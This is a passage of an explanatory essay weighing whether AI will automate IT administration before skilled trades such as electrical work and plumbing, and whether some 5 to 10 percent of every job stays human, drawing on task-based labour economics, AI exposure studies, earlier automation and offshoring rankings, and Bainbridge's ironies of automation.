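# Are IT jobs the first to be automated, and does the last 5 to 10 percent of every job stay human?

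## The two claims, and how economists divide a job into tasks

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. For most of its history, it has affected repetitive work first, such as weaving and assembly-line work, and later bookkeeping and connecting telephone calls. Now that AI systems can write, program and operate a computer, many people expect computer work to be automated first and manual workers in other people's buildings to keep their jobs longest.

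The first claim in this debate is that automation will reach IT administration before it reaches the skilled trades. The second is that some 5 to 10 percent of the work in any profession resists automation, so every occupation stays partly human. Some people accept the second claim but take no comfort from it, since the remaining work may need only a few people.

IT administration means running an organisation's computers, networks, user accounts and servers, but does not include writing software. The skilled trades are manual occupations that need long practical training, such as electrician, plumber or welder.

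In December 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, said he expects "the jobs that you can do behind a keyboard" to be automated first, with trades such as plumbing following in time (Fortune, 2025). This claim is only about order. It would hold if plumbers lost their work a year after network administrators did, or if AI took over most of IT administration and then made no progress on plumbing for fifty years.

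The claim that the last 5 to 10 percent of every job stays human circulates mostly as career advice. Bansal (2025), in *The 5% Rule*, tells readers that AI is "truly incredible at about 95% of tasks" and that the other 5 percent makes them irreplaceable. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offered a 10 percent version at a press briefing in May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 percent, and that part expands to fill the day. Neither side can easily cite Amodei for support, however, because he had warned in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he returned to a darker tone a month after the briefing, according to a later Fortune article (2026).

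### An IT administrator's day and an electrician's

A network administrator at a company of a few hundred people might start her day by checking in the logs that the software's scheduled overnight backups finished. She then resets passwords for two colleagues, gives a new accountant access to the finance files only, and closes the account of someone who left on Friday. She installs an update, renews some software licences, and investigates a server that has slowed down since the morning. She finds a failing disk and walks to the server room to replace it. In the afternoon she works on a plan for securing the network.

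The day is a composite drawn mostly from O*NET OnLine's *Network and Computer Systems Administrators*, an entry in the US Labor Department's database of occupations. The forgotten passwords come from the careers publisher Vault, and the broken part from a shorter profile, O*NET's *Network & Computer Systems Administrators*. Apart from the disk, she could have done everything on the list from another continent.

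An electrician wiring a renovated office starts from a blueprint or a sketch he makes, and works out where the local building code allows cables. Then he measures and cuts conduit, the tube that carries heavier cable, places it inside the walls and pulls the wires through. He strips and splices the ends, fastens boxes to the wall, connects the circuits to the breakers and tests them, doing some of this work from a ladder. When someone reports a dead circuit in another building, he goes there with a meter to find the fault. Between these tasks, he prices a job and orders materials.

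O*NET OnLine's *Electricians* lists nearly all of these tasks and adds survey answers about the work. Ninety-six percent of respondents use their hands continually or almost continually, and 84 percent bend or twist their bodies as often. Ninety-three percent said the job is "not at all" automated. These answers describe how electricians work now, so they are weak evidence about what a machine could do.

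### The grid of 2003

Economists who study automation usually ask which of a worker's tasks a machine can do, rather than whether it can replace the worker. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes most jobs as "bundles of interconnected tasks". Its example is a gardener, who mows and weeds but also diagnoses pests, designs gardens and placates difficult clients, so a weeding robot would do only one part of the job.

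In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used this approach to build a theory of how computers change jobs. They sorted tasks by whether they are cognitive or manual, and by whether they are routine. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. This has little to do with how often people do the task or how dull they find it. Millions of people drive through city traffic every day without much thought, but Autor and colleagues classed it as non-routine because nobody could write down the rules. They took this point from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Economists call such knowledge tacit.

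The two questions give four cells, with a prediction for each:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, bank-teller service. Computers replace much of the labour. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing. Computers make the workers more productive. |
| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Machines replace much of the labour. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers neither replace nor help much. |

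A bookkeeping clerk's work belongs in the top left. Autor and colleagues named bookkeepers among the workers whose functions computers had been taking over for three decades. An electrician's work belongs mainly in the bottom right, but fault-finding and layout planning belong in the top right, and some record-keeping belongs in the top left. The IT administrator's job is harder to place. Diagnosing the slow server and planning network security are non-routine cognitive work. Checking that a backup finished and granting access by a fixed policy are routine, and swapping the disk is manual. On balance, her job belongs in the top right, though a good part of her morning's work belongs in the top left.

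The model behind the predictions fits on one line:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}$$

Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ is routine labour, $C$ is computer capital, $L_N$ is non-routine labour, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of non-routine work. Routine labour and computer capital are added together in the bracket, so an employer can swap one for the other, and pay for routine work cannot stay above the price of computing that does the same job. Non-routine labour multiplies the bracketed term, so each extra unit of computing makes non-routine labour more valuable. If $\beta$ is one half and the price of computing halves, pay for a unit of routine work also halves, while pay for a unit of non-routine work doubles.

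Autor and colleagues omitted non-routine manual work from the equation because they thought computers would neither replace it nor help with it much. Their theory therefore implied that computers would hurt the bookkeeping clerk, help the IT administrator with most of her tasks, and have little effect on the electrician.

The data mostly fit for the period they studied. They ranked the task content of American jobs against the 1960 distribution, with that year's average at the 50th percentile. By 1998 routine cognitive work had fallen to the 44th percentile, and non-routine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, had risen to the 62nd.

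The claim that IT jobs will be automated first reverses the earlier view. The 2003 theory considered the harder tasks of both IT administrators and electricians safe from automation. Informed opinion had changed little by the time Fortune (2015) reported a ranking by Tomaso Poggio, who studies learning in brains and machines at MIT. Poggio thought the engineers and scientists at the top and the plumbers at the bottom would be safe, while lawyers and financial advisers in the middle were at risk. The earlier view separated routine work from all other work (the columns of the grid), whereas people who expect IT to go first separate work on a screen from work on physical things (the rows).

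Autor and colleagues had allowed for this. They wrote that non-routine cognitive tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization" because a programmer had to spell out every instruction. A footnote mentions neural networks, software that learns patterns from examples, as a technology under development that had played little part so far. Today's AI systems are neural networks, so the assumption that someone must write down the rules no longer holds, but dividing jobs into tasks still works well enough. Another footnote, relevant to the electrician, cites the economist Herbert Simon's 1960 remark that control of the environment can substitute for flexibility. A machine that could never wire an old house might make the same connections on a factory bench, so the cell a manual task belongs in depends partly on where people do it.

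### Tasks that machines take and tasks that appear

The grid deals with tasks that already exist. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) added tasks that do not exist yet. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for workers when machines take over tasks that people used to do. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand when new tasks appear at which people do better than machines. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) also describes a productivity effect, in which automation lowers costs and the savings can raise demand for the work that people still do. Restrepo's example of displacement is a welding robot that is a perfect substitute for a person at welding car parts. The example deliberately covers only that task, not the rest of a welder's job.

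IT administration is itself a product of reinstatement, since the work didn't exist before computer networks. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) lists data administrators and computer support specialists among the occupations that emerged while machines were taking over other work. It also reports that about 70 percent of American software developers held new job titles in 2000. Occupations with 10 percentage points more new job titles at the start of a decade grew about 5 percent faster in employment over the next ten years.

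In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) estimated the size of both effects by comparing 500 demographic groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. When automation took 10 percent of a group's tasks, the group's wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups, and hours worked per person fell by 8.2 percent. When a group gained 10 percent in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5 percent and its hours per person by 26 percent. These comparisons leave out any benefit everyone got from cheaper goods, and a demographic group is not an occupation, so the estimates can't reliably be multiplied by nine to predict what happens to a job that is 90 percent automated. They do suggest that workers can lose substantial wages and hours while they still do most of their tasks. The theory also doesn't guarantee that new tasks go to the people who lost the old ones.

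### What the 5 to 10 percent could mean

No published measurement seems to support the figure. Amodei's 90 percent was a supposition, introduced with an "if". The nearest thing to data is a pair of Anthropic estimates from 2026, relayed by the newsletter Tahoor, that AI could in theory handle 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90 percent of those in office work. The remaining 6 and 10 percent resemble the claimed figure but don't measure how much work stays human, because such estimates concern exposure, the share of tasks that AI could speed up or perform. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that, in a widely used version, a task counts if a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for it, so a task can count even though a person still does it. The two estimates also cover only desk work, while the claim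 is about any profession.

It is unclear whether the 5 to 10 percent refers to tasks, hours or what customers pay for, and each measure would give a different answer. For example, O*NET OnLine lists 21 tasks for electricians, one of which is keeping their licence current. That is nearly 5 percent of the tasks, but no electrician spends that much of the year on it. The figure is best treated as a rule of thumb.

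People who repeat it also mean at least three different things. Some mean that machines cannot do certain tasks, which can stop being true as technology improves. In 2003 Autor and colleagues gave driving in city traffic and deciphering the handwriting on a cheque as examples of work that programmable rules could not handle, and machines now do both.

Others mean that a person has to answer for the result, whoever or whatever produced it. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* gives the example of the radiologist, who "signs the diagnosis, legally, with her name on it". Better software does not weaken this requirement, though a change in the law could end it immediately. It also protects electricians more than network administrators. Electricians often have to pass a licensing exam before they may do the work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, most employers require network administrators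 to have a degree, but an employer can drop that requirement without a change in the law.

The most hopeful version is that if part of every profession stays human, the people in it stay employed. This does not follow from either of the other two versions. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans examines Amodei's remark using the example of a lawyer whose routine document review is automated. She may spend the time saved on strategy and on understanding her client, and the better, cheaper service may attract more clients. Or there may be less legal work for people to do, and fewer lawyers. Either outcome is possible even if 10 percent of the work always stays human.

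An occupation can survive while many of its jobs disappear, as the accounting clerks in the top left of the grid show. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares today's clerks with those of about forty years ago, who spent their days recording transactions and reconciling statements. Since then, clerks' wages have risen by 39 percent and their employment has fallen by 32 percent.

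## The case that IT work is automated before the skilled trades

The best-known forecasts come from people who run AI companies, and they concern office work in general rather than IT administration. In May 2025, Amodei warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. About a year later he made much the same prediction on Fox News, according to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, and named finance, consulting, law and tech. He again allowed one to five years, which moves the end of the window to around 2031. This time he predicted the loss of up to half of the jobs, so a much smaller loss would also fit the prediction.

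Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, predicted a shorter timeline. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that within 12 to 18 months (February to August 2027), AI would fully automate most of the tasks white-collar workers do "sitting down at a computer", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. His examples were lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, but the description also fits an IT administrator's work, except for physical tasks in the server room. He also expected AI to reach human-level performance on most professional tasks, which could happen while employers still pay people to do them.

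Fortune (2026) described Suleyman's remarks as part of a series of similar predictions by AI leaders. Both men run businesses that sell AI for office work, so they are well informed about the technology and have a reason to promote it.

Neither forecast compares office workers with plumbers, but researchers such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton do. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025 that becoming a plumber was a good bet, because machines would need a long time to match people at physical manipulation. He gave no date. An apprentice who starts at 18 hopes for forty years of work, so plumbing would not be a good bet just because office work is automated first.

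### Why computer work might go first

Almost everything an IT administrator handles already exists as data. The backup log is text, the request for access arrives as a message, and the remedy is usually a command or a changed setting. A program can read the problem and carry out the fix without sensors or hands. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated which American jobs language models could affect. They noted that researchers had already got models to operate search engines and other programs, and thought that, taken to the limit, this might let models do any task that people typically do at a computer. By contrast, an electrician's dead circuit is behind plaster. A model can suggest where the fault probably is, but someone still has to drive there and test the circuit with a meter.

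Language models also learn from text, and IT workers have written a great deal of it, including manuals, configuration files, and forum threads in which one person pastes an error message and another posts the fix. Much less text exists about how hard you can pull a cable through conduit before the insulation tears. Electricians learn that by feel, and a robot maker has to collect the same knowledge by having people or robots make the movements. IT's advantage in training text is smaller inside a particular company, because public forums don't cover local rules such as why the accounts server must never restart on a Thursday.

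The results of many IT tasks are also easy to check. If an AI system restores a backup, another program can compare the restored files with the originals, and if it resets a password, the user can test it by logging in. Developers can therefore let a model attempt such tasks many thousands of times in training and reward the attempts that work. Employers can use the same checks to catch mistakes later. Electricians test their wiring too, but a robot would have to install the wiring before anyone could test it, and each failed attempt would use up cable and might damage a wall. Some IT work is harder to check, however. If a new accountant is given access to too many files, nobody may notice until someone abuses that access, and it may take years to find out whether a security plan works.

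Once a machine can do a job, how quickly it spreads depends partly on how easily it can be copied. A provider whose model can diagnose a slow server can run ten thousand copies as soon as it has enough computers, whereas a company with one good wiring robot must build, deliver and maintain each additional one. So IT administration could change quickly after AI becomes good enough at it, and the trades would probably change more slowly. We can't infer from this when machines will become good enough at either kind of work. Connecting the software to an employer's own systems can also be expensive, even if each extra copy is nearly free.

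The last reason is that AI developers are programmers, so they tend to automate programming early because they know the work, can judge the results, and gain from it immediately. Suleyman described the shift as already under way in software, according to The Decoder. Eloundou and colleagues pointed out that the process might reinforce itself, since a sufficiently good model can help build the tools that make it more useful. This is indirect evidence for IT administration. An administrator writes scripts and edits configuration files, so models trained to write code affect her work, but diagnosing a network is a different job from programming.

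### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This pattern, in which what is easy for people can be hardest for machines and vice versa, is now known as Moravec's paradox.

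Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, grasping and balancing for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made people so good at these things that they don't notice the computation involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it. If he was right, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how long it will stay human. For example, planning a secure network may be easier to automate than recognising a junction box under a layer of dust, even though only the planning can take years of study.

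According to *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), robots of the time had trouble identifying objects in cluttered scenes, such as most homes. They handled irregular objects badly, and when they dropped something, they often could not identify the error and recover. Methods that worked were unreliable across the small variations that arise when a robot repeats a task thousands of times a day. Frey and Osborne doubted that engineers would fully solve these problems within a decade or two, or by some time between 2023 and 2033, though robots have improved since 2013.

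They also described ways around the problem. Kiva Systems, a warehouse robot company that Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on the floor so that its robots could track their location. Builders, particularly in Japan, were moving construction work into factories, where robots could do it under controlled conditions. The paradox therefore protects some tradespeople more than others. It gives a lot of protection to a plumber under the sink of a hundred-year-old house but very little to a welder who makes the same joint all day at a factory bench.

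### How researchers score exposure

The arguments above are about what we should expect. To get numbers, researchers went through occupations task by task and assessed what a language model could do with each task.

Eloundou and colleagues started from O*NET, which gave them 19,265 tasks. A task scores 1 if a chat model alone could halve the time it takes with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about, 0.5 if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and 0 otherwise. The scorers were the researchers themselves, hired annotators, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. An occupation's theoretical exposure is the weighted average of its scores:

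$$E = \sum_t w_t s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of task $t$ and $w_t$ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Eloundou and colleagues gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplementary ones.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, added data on what people actually do with Claude, the company's model. They call the result observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude's records contain enough use of it for work. It gets full weight if Claude does the task automatically and half weight if Claude assists a person. They then average the tasks by the time workers spend on them. In simplified form:

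$$O = \sum_t w_t u_t$$

where $u_t$ is 1 for automated use, 0.5 for use that assists, and 0 for tasks that don't count, and $w_t$ is now the share of working time.

Suppose the network administrator's week consists of just five tasks. The time shares and scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical score | Use of AI at work | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
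| Checking backups | 10% | 0.5 | Automated | 1 |
| Managing accounts and access | 25% | 0.5 | Too little to count | 0 |
| Diagnosing faults | 30% | 1 | Assists a person | 0.5 |
| Planning network security | 20% | 1 | Assists a person | 0.5 |
| Replacing hardware | 15% | 0 | None | 0 |

$$E = 0.10(0.5) + 0.25(0.5) + 0.30(1) + 0.20(1) + 0.15(0) = 0.675$$

$$O = 0.10(1) + 0.25(0) + 0.30(0.5) + 0.20(0.5) + 0.15(0) = 0.35$$

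Her job is 67.5 percent exposed in theory and 35 percent in practice. Checking backups scores higher in practice than in theory because its theoretical score lost half a point for needing software that did not exist yet. In this example, somebody has since built that software.

Neither figure is the share of her time that AI saves. If AI exactly halved the time for the two tasks that score 1 in theory, she would save 25 percent of her week, or 42.5 percent if it halved all four exposed tasks. Her employer also can't tell from either figure how many administrators to keep.

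Computer and mathematical occupations had an observed exposure of 33 percent, compared with a theoretical exposure of 94 percent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were at 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers had zero observed exposure because their tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's records. Massenkoff and McCrory give cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders as examples.

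These numbers are weaker evidence than IT-first arguments assume, although they appear to match the order that Bengio and Hinton expect. The 75 percent figure is for programmers. IT administrators are in the same broad category, but its average is less than half that, so the figure for administrators could be far lower. The usage data also come from a single company's model, so they leave out administrators who rely on a competitor's assistant.

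Low scores have a worse problem. Both measures cover only exposure to language models, so a task that requires hands scores 0 almost by definition. If a company began selling an excellent plumbing robot tomorrow, plumbers' exposure scores would not change. A low score is good evidence that chatbots won't replace a worker, but it is not evidence about whether robots will.

The scores seem to track what people use AI for. Of the tasks that appeared in Claude's records, Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97 percent as at least partly feasible in 2023. But their method is imperfect. People and GPT-4 agreed on a task's score only about two thirds of the time, and the method rated barbers as fairly exposed.

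There is much weaker evidence that exposure predicts job losses. Massenkoff and McCrory compared their measure with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was only 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, and theoretical exposure alone showed no such relationship. These projections are also forecasts, and the two economists say that past ones added little to extending existing trends. They also found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

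The link is weak partly because average exposure doesn't show how exposure is spread across a job's tasks. Hampole and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied American firms' use of AI and machine learning from 2010 to 2023. Higher average exposure reduced demand for an occupation, but when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, workers could move their effort to the others, which offset some of the lost demand.

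Imas argues that the number of tasks in a job matters too. A management consultant is highly exposed but does seven or eight different things, while a long-haul truck driver mostly does one. If automating a task costs an employer $10 million, the investment is worth far more when that task is the only one left, because the employer no longer has to pay the worker's wage. By this reasoning, the truck driver may be at greater risk than the consultant despite his lower exposure score. An IT administrator does a mixture of tasks and so seems closer to the consultant, while some factory tradespeople seem closer to the driver.

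### Two earlier rankings

Economists and engineers have ranked occupations like this before, and two of the rankings are old enough to check. Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 how likely computers and robots were to take over each of 702 occupations. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, studied a different threat and rated 817 occupations from 0 to 100 by how easily the work could move to cheaper countries.

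| Occupation | Frey and Osborne: probability of automation | Blinder: how easy to move abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Network administrators | 0.03 | 50 |
| Electricians | 0.15 | 25 or below |
| Plumbers | 0.35 | 25 or below |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | 100 |
| IT support workers | 0.65 | 92 for some, 68 for others |
| Carpenters | 0.72 | 25 or below |
| Welders | 0.94 | 70 |

Frey and Osborne estimated that network administrators were far less likely to be automated than plumbers, and less likely than electricians. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations was automatable, then trained a statistical model to predict those judgements from nine O*NET ratings and applied it to the full list. The ratings covered three things they thought would limit automation: dexterity and cramped workspaces, creativity, and social skill. None of the ratings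 measured whether the work is done on a screen. Network administration takes little dexterity, so its very low probability of automation presumably came from the creative and social ratings. Language models have since become good at much of the creative and social work that Frey and Osborne expected to be hard to automate.

Events haven't refuted the ranking, since neither administrators nor plumbers have disappeared, but the ranking gives reason to doubt any confident ordering. It puts the probability of automation at 0.03 for administrators and 0.65 for IT support workers, which is odd because people in both jobs reset passwords. High probabilities didn't translate into lost jobs either. Silicon Continent points out that accountants and auditors were at 0.94, yet about a decade later the US still had 1.6 million of them, with official projections of 5 percent growth through 2034.

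Expert opinion had begun to shift before chatbots arrived. In *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019) asked 156 specialists which tasks existing technology could automate, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely). They then used a model to extend the answers to other work. Office, administrative and sales jobs were rated highly automatable. Heating and air-conditioning mechanics scored 2.38, closer to "mostly not" (2) than to "mostly" (3). In 2013, Frey and Osborne had given the same mechanics a 0.65 probability of automation. The 2019 study covered existing technology and the 2013 study covered the future, so I wouldn't rely much on the comparison, but it suggests that computer-based work will be automated first.

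Blinder's ranking is the more uncomfortable precedent for people who expect IT to be automated first, because he reasoned much as they do. He asked whether a worker has to be at a particular place in the United States, and whether the service loses quality when it is delivered electronically. He thought this mattered more than whether the work was routine, which Autor and colleagues had asked. He gave programmers the maximum score for offshorability and put electricians and plumbers in the group he considered virtually impossible to move offshore. He placed network administrators just below his cutoff for offshorable work. He estimated that 22 to 29 percent of American jobs were or would become offshorable within a decade or two, but stressed that employers would actually move far fewer.

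Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, found that among 414 of these occupations, the ones with high scores had grown no more slowly than the ones with low scores. The share of people working from home had risen most in the occupations that Blinder thought easiest to send abroad. Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, which makes its money from remote freelancing, so the finding suited his employer, but the job counts came from a government survey.

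Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes New York Times figures for 26 occupations that Blinder had called highly offshorable. Fifteen of them, including actuaries, had added jobs, and 11, including data-entry workers, had lost them. Together the 26 had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years, while the next most offshorable group had gained more than 1.5 million.

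So a job can be easy to do from anywhere and still stay where it is. How far this applies to AI depends on why the jobs stayed. Part of Ozimek's explanation was that American workers share a language and culture with American clients, which is weak protection against a model that already writes fluent English. Costs also differ, because an employer who moved a help desk abroad still had to pay every extra worker. Blinder also mentioned reports that Indian companies were already running short of skilled staff. Finally, Blinder's forecast was for a decade or two, and Ozimek's data cover only about the first ten years.

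In one respect, though, offshoring a job was easier than automating it. A skilled technician in Bangalore in 2007 could take over nearly all of a remote job, including the awkward phone calls and the problems nobody had written down. An employer who wants AI to do the same job needs a system that can also handle those parts, or a person to handle them alongside it.

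## The case that every job keeps a human remainder

At an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York in May 2026, Amodei said that everyone would do the 10 percent of a job that AI doesn't do, and that this would make them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was recalling arguments by Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management.

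The tenfold figure is simple arithmetic. If machines do a share $p$ of the work instantly, the amount a worker can get through in a day rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

which is 10 when $p$ is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Amodei mentioned it by name. It gives a maximum. If the worker also spends a tenth of her old working day checking what the machines did, she gets through five times as much.

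We can't predict from this arithmetic how many workers an employer will want. A company whose administrators can each do ten times as much might run far better systems or keep only one administrator in ten, depending partly on demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity customers buy when the price falls by one percent. Amodei made a similar point at the briefing, saying that companies can do the same with less or do more with the same. In a Bloomberg interview that June, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he mentioned the tenfold gain within fifteen seconds of repeating his forecast about entry-level jobs, so he evidently sees no contradiction between them.

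Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks the effect on workers depends on more than demand. For workers to benefit, they have to use the time that automation frees to do their remaining work better, and the employer has to keep that work in one job instead of dividing it among specialists. The effect also depends on which tasks are automated. If software takes over an administrator's password resets and leaves her to diagnose faults, fewer people can do the remaining work, so her pay may rise even as employment falls. Her pay may fall if software instead diagnoses the faults and leaves her to swap disks, because more people can do that job.

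All of this assumes that some human work remains in every job, and at present it does. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, who holds that post, wrote in July 2026 that no job in the O\*NET database has all of its tasks handled by Claude. He added that people who know their field succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it goes wrong. These findings cover only one company's model in one year. People who expect the remainder to last have four main reasons, which don't all apply to the same work.

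### Knowledge that nobody has recorded

Tasks that depend on the tacit knowledge Polanyi described are easier to automate than they were in 2003 because programs can now learn from examples, though the programs still need examples to learn from.

Suppose an administrator has worked at the same company for nine years. When the Friday invoice run stalls, she checks an old print server first, and she's usually right, though she can't say exactly what tipped her off. If no log or ticket records what she noticed, a model has nothing to learn from. If her employer starts recording the work, a model might recognise the pattern as well as she does after two years of detailed tickets. It also might not, because a fault that occurs four times a year would leave only eight examples.

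Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggests asking whether you could break your own job into well-defined tasks, so that automating every one of them would automate the job. He suspects that most people will say no (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thinks breaking a job into tasks looks more plausible for other people's jobs because we don't see their nuances. His point is a fair warning about O\*NET's list of an administrator's tasks, which leaves out the print server and everything like it. It is weaker evidence that the leftover knowledge is large, since people may also overrate the subtlety of their own work.

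Some knowledge goes unrecorded because people don't want to share it. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues in Silicon Continent that a manager often depends on things colleagues keep to themselves because telling everyone would weaken their bargaining position. In IT, a sales director might object that a new login rule slows her staff down, when her real reason is that six of them share one account. She won't put that in a ticket, but she may tell an administrator she has known for years. Better software doesn't obviously solve this problem, although some people may find it easier to admit such things to a machine.

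### The ten hardest tickets

If an IT help desk receives 200 requests, or tickets, a day and an AI agent closes 95 percent of them, people still have 10 to handle. The amount of work left depends on how long those 10 take.

How much work the agent removes depends on how long those 10 tickets take. Suppose each of the 190 easy tickets used to take five minutes and each of the 10 hard ones ninety. The easy tickets then took 950 minutes a day and the hard ones 900, so the agent closes 95 percent of the tickets but removes only 51 percent of the work. These times are invented, but the problem is general. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating reviews inside organisations, also notes that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. A claim that AI can do 95 percent of a job is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether that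 means 95 percent of the requests or 95 percent of the hours.

Employers may also have good reasons to stop at 95 percent. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat automation as a choice of how accurate to make a system. Accuracy gets more expensive as it rises, and going from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than the earlier improvements. Once further accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves, it is cheaper to let people handle the rest. Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 tasks that involve computer vision, using a survey of 3,778 experts to establish how accurately each task has to be done. For a single firm buying its own system, work accounting for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks was worth automating, mostly in part.

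Li and colleagues think this remainder can be permanent, but their results show how it could shrink. When many firms share one AI service, they split the cost of making it accurate, and the systems worth buying leave people only a small share of the task. Password resets are much the same everywhere, so a vendor can spread that cost over thousands of customers, but a service that handles faults in the link between one company's payroll software and its fifteen-year-old database would have only one customer. The exceptions most likely to stay human are therefore those specific to one company, and large companies with old systems probably have more of them.

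The people who get the leftover tickets may also become worse at handling them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in chemical plants and other process industries. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave him the tasks they can't work out how to automate, and expect him to take over when something goes wrong. But control skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge is harder to recall when people seldom need it. An operator who takes over also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

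She also thought that the first generation of automated plants might be relying on skills that later operators would never acquire. The same could happen at the help desk. Technicians who have closed thousands of easy tickets know what normal looks like, which helps them with the strange ones, but a technician hired after the agent is introduced will have seen only strange ones. If lack of practice means the 10 hard tickets take two hours each, the department spends 1,200 minutes on them and the saving falls from 51 percent to 35 percent.

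It's fairly easy to see why an employer might let this happen. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models the share of tasks completed correctly while the AI is working as

$$q = \alpha + \delta h(s - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the AI's success rate on its own, $s$ is the worker's, $h$ is how much the worker takes part, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is how much taking part affects the result. Say the AI gets 95 percent of tickets right and a junior technician 80 percent, with $\delta$ at one half and $h$ at 1. Letting the technician take part lowers the success rate to 87.5 percent, or 15 fewer correct tickets out of 200. That is the daily price of practice. When the AI is down, however, the success rate is just $s$. A technician in practice gets 160 tickets right, and one whose skill has slipped to 50 percent gets 100. The cost of practice shows up every day and the benefit only on bad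 days, so a manager under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to skip it.

Similar signs have appeared in programming. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) links incomplete checking of AI-written code to developers losing their understanding of it, though it finds that shared team conventions can also preserve some understanding. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) concludes that coding agents raise productivity but harm understanding. An administrator who lets an agent write her backup scripts also risks losing her understanding of them, and she may find that out when a restore fails.

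Bainbridge supports the claim that people stay in the system, but she is much less reassuring about the quality of their jobs. She called monitoring an automatic process "very boring but very responsible", and knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process back to manual.

### Tasks that are expensive to separate

Even if an AI system can do one of an administrator's tasks perfectly well, her employer still has to separate that task from the rest of her job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job as a bundle of two tasks. AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone while a person does the other. If splitting the tasks costs the employer little, the bundle is weak, so AI takes over one task and the job narrows. If splitting them costs a lot, the bundle is strong, and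 AI improves the work without replacing the person.

Closing the accounts of people who have left is only weakly bundled with an administrator's other tasks, because the personnel system can send a list and a program can close the accounts overnight. Garicano's essay gives three traits that make bundles stronger, and all three occur in other parts of IT.

One is unpredictable demand. A user reports that she can't log in. She might have forgotten her password, or somebody in another country might have changed it an hour ago. If the ticket doesn't show which, someone or something has to examine both kinds of case before the company can send the easy ones to the AI and the dangerous ones to a person. The essay describes a customer service firm in Hangzhou, China, that had used its own specialised model for two years and still found human agents indispensable. A senior manager there said that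 splitting off the routine work would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes" and cost too much to coordinate. Help desks are similar enough to customer service for this to be relevant, although it is one firm's account.

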